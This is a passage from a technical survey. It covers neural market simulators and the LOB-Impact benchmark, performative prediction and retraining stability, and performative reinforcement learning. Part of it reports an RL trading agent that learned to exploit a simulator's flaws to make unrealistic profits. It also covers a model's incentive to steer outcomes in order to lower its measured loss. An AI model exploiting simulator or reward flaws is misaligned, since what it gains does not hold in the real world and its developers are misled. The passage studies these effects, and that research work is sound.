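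The word "counterfactual" can obscure the difference between resembling a real market and reacting like one. In *FlowLOB* (2026), a counterfactual is a generated market in which the user has set some condition unusually high or low. The paper tests whether this market has the statistics of real markets in that condition, but not how it reacts when someone trades.

### The LOB-Impact benchmark

*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reaction directly. It compared five neural generators, trained only to predict the next message, with eight simpler baselines, including replay. The neural models were trained on 2022 to 2025 records for eight stocks. The tests used five stocks in January 2026: AMD, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Alphabet and Electronic Arts (EA). EA was not in the training data.

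In the first phase, each model generates trading with no outside orders. In real markets, buys tend to follow buys, but prices don't trend much because other traders absorb the pressure. If a simulator reproduces the streaks of buying but not the absorption, its price becomes predictable and an agent can make money that it couldn't make in a real market. This phase therefore measures how quickly the streaks fade, whether the price spreads out like a random walk, and whether it drifts. Every neural model failed on every stock. On AMD, their price drift over a simulation run ranged from 9 ticks up to 251 ticks down, while the real drift was about zero.

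The second phase adds a metaorder of 100 market orders, each the stock's median order size. For AMD, the agent buys 20 shares after about every 400 generated messages, so it accounts for 10% of market orders and completes the purchase in about 40,000 messages. The researchers also simulated an equivalent sale and took half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any drift. For example, if the true impact is 30 ticks and the price is drifting down by 18, the price changes by +12 ticks during the purchase and −48 during the sale, and half the difference is 30.

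The researchers ran each neural model's metaorder test twice, from the same starting data and random seeds. In the "visible" run, the added orders change the book and appear in the model's input. In the "blind" run, the orders still use up shares in the simulated book, but the researchers hide the orders and their effect on the book from the model, so it runs as if they had never been placed. The blind run therefore contains only direct impact, and the difference between the two runs is the model's reaction.

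This control is necessary because the shape of the impact curve doesn't show what produced it. On AMD, three baselines that only replayed history and shifted the price by a programmed rule produced exponents of 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural models.

The third phase tests whether the price falls back. The researchers added ten orders, stopped, and let the model run for ten times as long as the buying had taken. The impact of a real metaorder falls to about half its peak over such a period.

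### Too much impact and no recovery

All five neural models produced a measurable impact law on all five stocks. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and in all 25 cases the 95% confidence interval excluded 0.5, the exponent in the square-root law. Peak impact in the visible run was always at least three times that in the blind run, and in 16 cases it was more than ten times. The models had learned to react, but they reacted too strongly, and the price didn't recover convincingly afterwards.

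The table shows the results for AMD. The second column is a LOB-Bench measure of distance from real order flow, where lower is better. The amplitude is the constant Y in the square-root law. The last column shows the impact remaining at the end of the third phase as a fraction of its peak.

| Model | Distance from real flow | Exponent | Amplitude | Visible ÷ blind | Impact remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
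| Real market | – | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | – | about 0.5 |
| Historical replay | 0.060 | no law | no law | – | – |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 21 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 26 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.6 | 12 | 0.88 |

The amplitudes were 4 to 17 times the real figure. On EA, the stock the models had not trained on, they ranged from 12 to 50. Some baselines had amplitudes that were too low. A queue-reactive model, from the same family as the one Espana and colleagues used to train their agent, had an amplitude of only 0.09 on AMD.

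In four of the five models, the price of AMD kept moving in the direction of the trade after the last order. It fell back in GDN, but GDN's price also drifted down by 127 ticks without any orders, so the fall may not be a recovery. The third phase is a fairly coarse test that might miss a weak recovery, because a baseline with permanent impact built in ended at 0.95, not far from the 0.89 and 0.81 of two baselines with built-in recovery. But a price that keeps rising is clearly wrong.

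Historical replay produced no law on any stock, although replay does show direct impact. Order size probably explains this. Coletta and colleagues' purchase made up 70% of trading, whereas the benchmark's orders are small, and hundreds of recorded messages arrive between them, which gives the book time to return to its recorded state.

The table also shows that the statistical scores are a poor guide to impact. Replay has the lowest statistical distance but does not react at all. Mamba3 imitates real order flow better than S5-120M does, but its impact exponent and amplitude are further from the real ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the rankings for imitation and for realism of the exponent ranged from +0.54 on Alphabet to −0.71 on Microsoft, where the better imitators tended to have less realistic exponents.

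### How far the results extend

Nigmatulin and colleagues tested one participation rate, one order size, one shape of metaorder and one month of trading on one exchange. They warn that the exponent depends on these choices and that a mildly unusual month could shift it by more than its margin of error.

*M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another recent generator, did better on the exponent. Trained on 800 Chinese stocks, it produced exponents of 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales. The metaorders lasted 300 seconds and made up between 0.1% and 1% of trading, much less than the benchmark's 10%. The paper compares runs with and without the metaorder, which measures direct impact and the model's reaction together. Running the blind and recovery tests on M3 would be informative.

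Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the missing recovery to the models' short memory. For the price to return to its earlier level, the model has to retain some record of that level. Three of their models used context windows of 500 messages and two used 4,000, while a metaorder on AMD spans about 40,000. The models with longer windows also showed no recovery, but their windows covered only about a tenth of the metaorder, so the explanation remains untested.

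The double counting described in *Microstructure Modes* might also contribute. A model that has learned that buys follow buys would generate more purchases after each one the agent added. These would push the price too high and keep pushing it up after the agent stopped. If so, a longer memory might not be enough to fix the amplitude. Counting the buy and sell orders that the model generates in the visible and blind runs would help test this.

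### What an agent would learn in such a market

An execution agent trained in one of these simulators would learn that large orders cost far more than they do. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling an order raises its impact by 87%, compared with 41% under the square-root law. The amplitude of the impact matters even more. In the earlier invented trade, the most profitable purchase was 4% of daily volume. If the simulator made impact four times its real size, the agent would learn to buy only 0.25% and would earn about $417 in the real market instead of $2,667.

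Coletta and colleagues argue that a simulator should be too hard rather than too easy, and for an agent that only buys, excessive impact errs on the safe side. But the missing recovery makes another strategy too easy. Suppose an agent buys, raising the price by a peak amount P, and later sells the same number of shares, which pushes the price down along the same curve. With exponent δ, the average share changes hands after 1/(1 + δ) of the full move. If the price has settled at eP above its starting point when the sale begins, the profit per share is

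P(e − 2/(1 + δ)).

The agent loses about 0.8P with the real market's exponent of 0.5 and half the impact remaining, and gains about 0.3P with Mamba3-4k's figures for AMD. The estimate is rough because it ignores trading fees and the bid-ask spread, and because the two measurements come from metaorders of different lengths. Still, it suggests that an agent could learn to profit in the simulator by pushing the price up and selling into the rise, and would lose money doing the same in a real market.

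Coletta and colleagues found an agent doing something similar in LOBGAN, an earlier generative simulator. The simulated price depended heavily on the balance between buy and sell offers at the best prices. A hand-written strategy exploited this by keeping a large buy offer and a small sell offer in the book. The imbalance pushed the price up while the strategy accumulated shares, which it then sold at a profit. The researchers also trained a reinforcement-learning agent that observed only its own holdings and the gap between bid and ask. It learned a mixture of this trick and a simple market-making strategy that was also unrealistically profitable.

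LOBGAN would have seemed realistic on a test of market orders alone. Its impact curve for those orders had roughly the right shape, and about two thirds of the peak impact remained after the purchase, in line with some measurements of real markets. Its weakness was its response to limit orders, which the LOB-Impact benchmark doesn't inject. Giving LOBGAN a broader set of market data to work from made the strategies that exploited it less profitable but did not eliminate them. The researchers proposed including trading agents in the generator's training, so that it would be exposed to attempts to exploit it before anyone used it to train a policy.

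## Retraining a predictor on data it has changed

Most developers have no simulator of how people will react to a model, so they rely on repeated retraining. *Performative Prediction* gave the first general account of where this process leads for models that make predictions. (Policies that act over many steps need an extension, which the next section covers.)

The framework rests on a *distribution map*, D(θ). This is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, the counterpart of the induced environment M(π). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on one data point z, made up of some features and an outcome. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it induces:

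PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. A performatively optimal model minimises PR(θ), taking both into account. Retraining takes the data from the current model θₜ as fixed and chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A performatively stable model is one that this step returns unchanged.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

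Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a visible mark x, either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the effect of the mark and ε is the effect of the forecast. The forecast changes the outcome, much as pupils may do better when their teachers expect them to. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

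Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time, so the best fit is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the rate to 74%, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ, so the gap between θ and 0.25 shrinks to a fifth of its previous size. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts heads 75% of the time and the coins land heads 75% of the time, so retraining no longer changes the model.

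The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, yet another model has a lower performative risk. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) works through the example by splitting the risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = [¼ − (μ + εθ)²] + (μ + εθ − θ)².

The first part is the variance of the coin, which no forecast can remove. The second is the squared error of the forecast.

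| Model | θ | Forecast for +1 coins | Actual rate | Variance | Squared error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too confident by almost seven percentage points, but they make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

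Switching from the stable model to the optimal one illustrates the distinction between learning and steering. On the current data, the switch would raise the loss by 0.0069. The coins would then respond to the new forecasts, lowering the loss by 0.0111, for a net reduction of 0.0042. Ordinary training measures only the first effect, so it would not make the switch.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) examines how this incentive affects forecasts more generally. In its model, the realised probability is a weighted average of the forecast and an underlying probability, as it might be for a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose 70% of patients would recover anyway and the forecast's weight is 30%. By the paper's formulas, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is 85%, and 74.5% of patients recover. Once the weight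 reaches one half, the lowest-risk forecast is 100%, although only 85% recover. A naive forecaster who reports the 70% seen in past data is unbiased and does not change the recovery rate, but has a slightly higher loss.

When people react against the forecast, however, the researchers' one-round model gives the opposite result. The naive forecast, which ignores performativity, is then more biased than the one that minimises performative risk, and it also moves the outcome further.

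The gain from steering also depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions on the loss, a firm can gain at most a multiple of this quantity by steering, so a firm with no performative power can only learn. In a simple model of competition, performative power falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, because users of either can switch to the other.

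### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

The convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction* uses three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. To measure this, the researchers use the earth mover's distance between two distributions, which is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

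distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss in θ can change per unit of change in the data. The strong convexity α is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ. When α is high, the loss rises quickly as θ moves away from its single best value.

If ρ = εβ/α is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the coin example, α and β are both 2, so ρ is 0.2, which is the factor by which each round multiplied the forecast's distance from 0.25.

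The reason is easiest to see for models with a single parameter. If two such models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their loss curves differ by at most βεd at any point. The first curve has zero slope at its minimum, so the second curve's slope there is at most βεd in size. The second curve's slope rises by at least α per unit, so its minimum is at most βεd/α, or ρd, away from the first. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of its curve, which brings the two models closer together when ρ is below 1. Retraining leaves the stable model where it is, so it moves any other model towards the stable one.

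Retraining converges faster the further ρ is below 1. Cutting the distance to the stable model by a factor of 1,000 takes up to 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. Developers also have to train on samples instead of whole distributions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review results showing that, for ρ below 1, even a learner that updates and redeploys after every data point converges if its step sizes shrink suitably. Redeploying that often works well when the data respond weakly to the model, but collecting more data between deployments leads to faster convergence when the response is stronger.

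### Retraining that never settles

Suppose a model always forecasts the same number θ, between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces a 0, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. That produces a 1, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. No model is stable, because no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The best forecast is ½, which has an error of ½, while every other forecast has a larger error.

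The theorem doesn't apply here because an arbitrarily small change in θ can flip the outcome, so no finite ε limits the response. Such jumps occur wherever people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Researchers found that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

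Repeated retraining can fail to settle even when the data respond weakly and gradually to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y = εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the current θ is slightly positive, y is positive too, and retraining moves θ to −1. The next round moves it to +1. This happens for any positive ε, however small, because without curvature in the loss, a tiny change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other.

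### Converging to the worst model

The same researchers proved that when ρ is below 1, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/α, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, this bound is 0.4, and the true distance is 0.083.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the bound can be too loose to exclude anything. Its abstract counterexample can naturally be read as a bus company whose model sets the level of service θ, from 0 to 10. More frequent service attracts more passengers, so each bus carries z = 0.8θ. The company earns θz in fares and pays θ²/2 in costs.

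At full service, each bus carries 8 passengers and the profit is 80 − 50 = 30. The retrained model assumes that each bus will carry 8 passengers at any level of service, which makes 8 the most profitable level. After service is cut to 8, each bus carries only 6.4 passengers, so the next retraining cuts service to 6.4. Profit drops from 30 to 19.2 and then to 12.3. With repeated retraining, service, passengers and profit all converge to zero. The model is stable there because zero service is the most profitable level when nobody will ride.

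Here ρ is 0.8, well within the range where the theorem guarantees convergence. But once we account for the response, profit is 0.3θ², so the stable model is the worst available and full service is the best. The distance bound is 16, which rules nothing out because the scale only runs from 0 to 10.

In this example, running no buses is the best policy when ρ is below ½, but not when it is above. Miller and colleagues prove a more general result with the same threshold. If ρ is at most ½ and the distribution map satisfies an additional condition, performative risk is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, which helps algorithms that look for the optimum directly. For some kinds of response, it is convex however strong the response is. Convexity does not help retraining, because retraining never measures the slope of the performative risk.

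### Finding a stable model when the response is strong

When ρ reaches 1, retraining can fail even though a stable model exists. Another procedure might still find that model, but probably not efficiently in every case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even one approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists, but the search for it may have to follow an exponentially long path. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, the best known of which is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

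Their proof hides a hard problem inside the world's response. They choose a loss for which retraining simply returns the value z that the world produces. They then let the world respond with

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where T is a function with a fixed point, a θ for which T(θ) = θ, that is hard to find. A model is stable exactly when it is such a fixed point. Making λ small brings ρ as close to 1 as desired, although the solver must then find the stable model more precisely. The problem stays hard even if the loss is quadratic and the response is linear.

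The researchers also proved a limit that does not depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. If an algorithm can only submit a model and observe what retraining returns, the number of tries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These results concern the worst possible responses. A particular system with ρ above 1 may still settle quickly, because ρ is calculated from upper limits and actual responses can be milder. But a developer can't count on this, or tell from a few failed rounds of retraining whether a stable model is close or practically impossible to find.

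### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by using a collection of models instead of a single one. The developer picks a model from the collection at random for each use. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture generated.

They obtain one from any *no-regret* learner, an algorithm that updates its model after each round and guarantees that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Standard versions of gradient descent are no-regret learners when the loss is convex.

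No-regret guarantees hold for any sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the current model, so they hold however people respond to the model. Dividing the regret by T shows that the learner's average loss is almost as low as that of any fixed model on the same data. A mixture of the T models is approximately stable if this is also true on the full distributions D(θₜ), from which the learner sees only samples. It is, because the learner fixes each model before its sample is drawn, so the sampling errors average out to zero.

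In the alternating example, suppose the developer retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. Starting from a forecast of 1, the outcomes are 0 and then 1, so the third forecast is their average, ½. That produces a 0, and the following forecasts are ⅓, ½, ⅖ and ½. The forecasts approach ½, and in the long run half the outcomes are zeros and half are ones, so ½ is the best fixed forecast. Tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 0 and 1 would not achieve this, because the developer would be completely wrong every time, while a constant ½ would have a quarter of the loss on the same data.

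Stability in this sense is a property of the collection as a whole. If the developer deployed only the model ½, every outcome would be 0 and retraining would change the forecast again.

The method can require many deployments. With gradient descent on a convex loss, the remaining instability after T deployments shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters. For 20 parameters and the same tolerance, that is about 140 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. After each deployment, their algorithm uses the slope of the loss on the resulting data to discard part of the space of possible models. It then computes how much weight to give each model it has tried.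 They also show that, for high precision, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

A platform that can release a few dozen new models a year might find 140 deployments feasible. For a model with a million parameters, though, the same formula gives about seven million deployments. Gradient descent would then need fewer, because its count does not grow directly with the number of parameters, d. Both methods also require a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which some fixed model beats every mixture by at least 0.25.

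Their second paper connects the two kinds of stability when responses are weak. If ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models the paper's algorithm selects to get a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may fail.

### Drift and what survives it

The results so far assume that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic study a mixed setting, where a share w of the data comes from a source the model can't affect. They show that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w)ρ. If half the data are external, retraining can settle with ρ as high as 2.

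The external part weakens the feedback loop, but it may drift, and the stable model drifts with it. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and w is 0.5, so the factor is 0.75. If the stable model moves by one unit per round, retraining can fall up to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 units behind. Lee and Zrnic therefore bound the total excess loss by the total distance the stable model travels.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks which part of the data retraining preserves. Suppose the average outcome for an item x is s(x) + b·f(x), where s(x) is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model, f(x) is the model's prediction and b is the strength of its influence. Retraining with squared loss then gives

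fₜ₊₁(x) = s(x) + b·fₜ(x).

In Hardt's illustration, clicks depend 90% on where the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Each round of retraining therefore keeps 90% of the previous prediction and adds 10% of the quality. An initial error shrinks by 10% each round, so about a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. The predictions end up matching quality, even though quality affects clicks much less than ranking does.

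If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. A developer can prevent this by adding a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each update by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever b is between 0 and 1 + δ. The developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, which works for any positive b unless the process starts at exactly the opposite of the signal. Both methods preserve the ranking of the items but not their absolute values. Anagnostides and colleagues warn, more generally, that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

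The ranking is reliable only if the model influences all items equally. Hardt also derives the result for an influence b(x) that varies between items, and without a penalty the prediction settles at s(x)/(1 − b(x)). If one video has a signal of 0.10 and an influence of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.05 and an influence of 0.9, their predictions settle at 0.2 and 0.5. The video with the weaker signal ranks first because the model has more influence on its audience. The signal may also reflect something other than quality. If viewers click on alarming titles wherever the model ranks them, retraining will preserve that preference too.

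When the formula with a constant b holds, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the coin example, θ went from 0 to 0.2 to 0.24. The second change was a fifth of the first, so the influence is 0.2 and the stable value of θ is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. A developer could set θ to that value without further retraining. Outside drift makes the calculation unreliable because it also alters the size of the changes.

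Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If each new training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The analysis assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out sampling errors, which can cause models trained on their own output to lose rare kinds of text.

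### Stable rules and the people under them

Stability guarantees only that no other model would have had a lower loss on the data the stable model produced. A stable model can still make errors that every model would make on those data, and it can affect people in ways the loss doesn't measure. Both are easy to see in *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision.

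Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework. They simulate loan applicants who can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. These changes don't affect whether an applicant defaults. For this kind of problem, if ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a classifier whose loss is within a known distance of the lowest possible loss.

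In the usual model of such behaviour, everyone games the rule whenever they benefit, which makes the response abrupt. Suppose that applicants' true credit scores are evenly spread and that those with 50 or more repay. Anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points, and does so when that is enough to get the loan. The bank eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected.

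With a cutoff of 50, everyone with a true score from 40 to 49 shows a 50. Most applicants showing a 50 would default, so the retrained model raises the cutoff to 51. The cutoff rises by a point each round until it reaches 55, where the applicants showing exactly 55 have true scores from 45 to 55. Applicants with six of those eleven scores repay, so rejecting the whole group would cause more errors than accepting it, and the cutoff stops rising. At this stable cutoff, the bank still lends to applicants with true scores from 45 to 49, who default.

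A cutoff of 60 is also stable; Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a problem can have more than one stable point. It is optimal for the bank, which now makes no mistakes because nobody with a true score below 50 can reach the cutoff. But everyone with a true score from 50 to 59, who would have repaid anyway, must now make the effort to inflate their score. Economists and computer scientists call this effort the *social burden*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among optimal rules derived from a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, those that assume fully strategic behaviour impose the greatest social burden.

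Stability here also depends on everyone gaming the rule. If a tenth of applicants always show their true score, then at a cutoff of 55 the bank sees honest applicants with scores of 50 to 54 who would have repaid. Retraining lowers the cutoff to 50 to include them, the other applicants adjust, and the cutoff starts rising again, so no cutoff is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same fragility in the standard theory and cite a model with noisier responses that avoids it.

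The bank could try to find the optimal rule directly, but this is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, in the worst case, it is hard even to find a rule that can't be improved by changing a single label.

The bank's loss also omits the consequences of a default, which costs the lender money and leaves the borrower poorer. The usual loss function measures only whether the prediction was right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work on lending which found that common fairness rules, such as equalising error rates between groups, may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run, compared with having no such rule. Retraining can't correct for harm to borrowers, because the loss it minimises doesn't include it.

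## Policies that change their own rewards and dynamics

A policy's actions help determine the states it will have to act in later, whereas a predictor's forecast can change the outcome of a case but doesn't determine which case comes next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory of repeated retraining to this sequential setting. In its framework, deploying a policy π changes the rewards to r_π and the transition probabilities to P_π, while the states and available actions stay the same.

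*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives self-driving cars as one example of agents whose policies change their environment, because pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around them. The paper cites reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars. A driver who knows that such a car rarely takes risks may cut in front of it more often.

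### How the achievable behaviour moves

Researchers describe a policy's long-run behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, d(s, a). This is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ.

In an invented example, a car is either moving or waiting behind someone who has cut in. It starts in the moving state. While the car is moving, another driver cuts in at each step with probability p, and the car waits for one step before moving again. If γ is 0.9, the discounted visits to both states always add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With p at 0.1, about 9.2 of those visits are to the moving state and 0.8 to the waiting state. Other drivers learn that the car always gives way, and p rises to 0.5. The discounted visits become about 6.9 for moving and 3.1 for waiting. Although the car's policy hasn't changed, the car can no longer achieve its old occupancy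 measure.

In general, an occupancy measure is achievable only if the visits to every state balance:

Σₐ d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a) P_π(s | s′, a)

The left side is the total number of visits to s. On the right, ρ(s) is the probability of starting there, and the sum counts arrivals at s from all states s′ and actions a. Because P_π appears in the equation, deploying a policy changes which occupancy measures satisfy it. By contrast, a developer who retrains a predictor chooses from the same set of models every round.

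Collecting data is also harder. A lender that learns every applicant's outcome can use the same records to evaluate any model, but a policy's logs contain only the states it reached and the actions it took there. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume enough overlap that, for every state and action, the occupancy of the best policy in the new environment is at most B times that of the deployed policy. If the deployed policy never tries an action that the best policy would use, no finite B is large enough, and longer logs don't help.

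Randomising the actions solves only part of this problem. Bell and colleagues imagine a car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well do better in the trial. Drivers would behave differently around a fleet they knew to be careful every day. All the trial's data come from the environment that the random mixture induces, which is neither the environment of a careful fleet nor that of an aggressive one.

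### A stable policy that earns less

A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(π; M(π)) of any policy, while a performatively stable policy only has to be the best policy for its own M(π).

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions. If the policy plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, then

a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ,

where ε is a positive number below ¼. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so retraining moves the policy to b alone. At θ = 0 both actions pay ½, and the developer has no reason to change anything. This policy is stable and earns ½ per step.

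The average reward for any θ is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which peaks at ½ + ε/8 when the policy plays a in a quarter of steps (θ = ¼). With ε at 0.2, a then gives a reward of 0.45 and b gives 0.55, for an average of 0.525. Each use of a gives less reward than b would, but using a regularly raises the reward for b. Retraining treats both rewards as fixed, so it drops a. The average reward then falls to ½, and the new logs contain no uses of a.

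The loss in this example is at most about 6%, but it can be much larger in others. Bell and colleagues analyse a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, and compare it to driving. In driving terms, suppose a car holds its ground with probability q and otherwise yields. The average reward is 10q for holding its ground and 5 + 10q for yielding. Yielding always gives 5 more, whatever the car's reputation, so always yielding is the only stable policy, and its average reward is 5. A car that always held its ground would average 10.

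Bell and colleagues also prove that many standard learning algorithms can converge only to policies that are stable in this sense. The result covers agents that estimate the long-run reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes must be optimal given that policy. Some agents never converge. For example, an agent that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't settle on an even mixture of two actions, even when that mixture is the only stable policy. They also prove that in one problem with three actions, a common type of agent with a more gradual rule for choosing actions almost surely fails to converge, even though a stable policy exists.

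### Why the convergence proof needs a penalty

A policy's value, Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), is linear in its occupancy measure d. The maximum therefore lies at a corner of the achievable set, where the policy picks a single action in each state, and a tiny change in the rewards can move it to a different corner. Linear losses cause the same problem for predictors. If rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, a stable occupancy measure exists, but retraining may jump between corners without reaching it.

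Mandal and colleagues add curvature by subtracting a penalty, a technique called regularisation. Each round of retraining takes the current r_π and P_π as fixed and maximises

Σ d(s, a) r_π(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

over the achievable occupancy measures. The penalty favours spreading visits over many states and actions, and λ sets its strength. The policy then follows from the solution: in state s, it plays each action in proportion to d(s, a).

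The set of possible occupancy measures changes with the transitions. This is a further obstacle because the proof for predictors compares the minima of two loss curves over the same set of models. The researchers avoid it by solving the dual problem, which assigns each state a Lagrange multiplier for its balance equation. The multipliers can take any value whatever the transitions are, so a change in the environment alters only the curve, not the set. The researchers prove that retraining brings the multipliers closer together, then translate the result back into occupancy measures.

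Retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states. The sensitivities ε_r and ε_p are the most that the rewards and the transition probabilities can change per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The penalty must be strong compared with the environment's response, and much stronger when there are many states or when distant rewards count heavily. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable solution by at most the right-hand side divided by λ. This ratio corresponds to ρ for predictors.

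The condition tightens quickly as the number of states or the horizon grows. When the transitions respond to the policy, doubling the number of states multiplies the threshold by up to 5.7. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the policy's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10 steps to 100 and multiplies the threshold by 10,000.

Even in a small problem with 10 states, γ at 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000. If no step pays more than 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty dominates and the policy mostly spreads out its visits. Mandal and colleagues also bound how much reward a policy could gain by deviating from the penalised solution in its own environment. That bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶ and is about 10 million here, which is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed 10. Bringing it below 1 would require sensitivities of about one ten-billionth.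 Mandal and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to improve the bounds.

### Retraining in a grid world

Their experiments suggest that the threshold is far too conservative. A main agent moves a piece across a grid towards a goal with a reward of +1. Entering most cells brings a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, and entering a hazardous one brings a penalty of 0.5. Other agents, called followers, can override a move by majority vote, but each one that intervenes receives a penalty of 0.05. Each follower has a slightly wrong map, so some interventions are useless or harmful. The main agent starts with a policy that is nearly optimal if nobody intervenes, much like one trained in a frozen environment. After each round of retraining, the followers respond to its new policy.

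A parameter β controls how sharply the followers respond to the main agent's policy. When β is low, a small change in that policy shifts their choices slightly, and when β is high, it can make them switch abruptly. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, retraining converged when responses were smooth but not when β was 200. With β at 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and faster as λ rose further.

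Mandal and colleagues then replaced full retraining with a single step of gradient ascent per round. The policy also settled with step sizes up to roughly 1/λ, but diverged with larger ones. When the agent learned from sampled games instead of observing the followers' policy directly, it ended up near the stable solution, and more samples brought it closer. These experiments tested whether the policy stopped changing, but didn't compare its reward with that of the performatively optimal policy.

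### When the environment adjusts gradually

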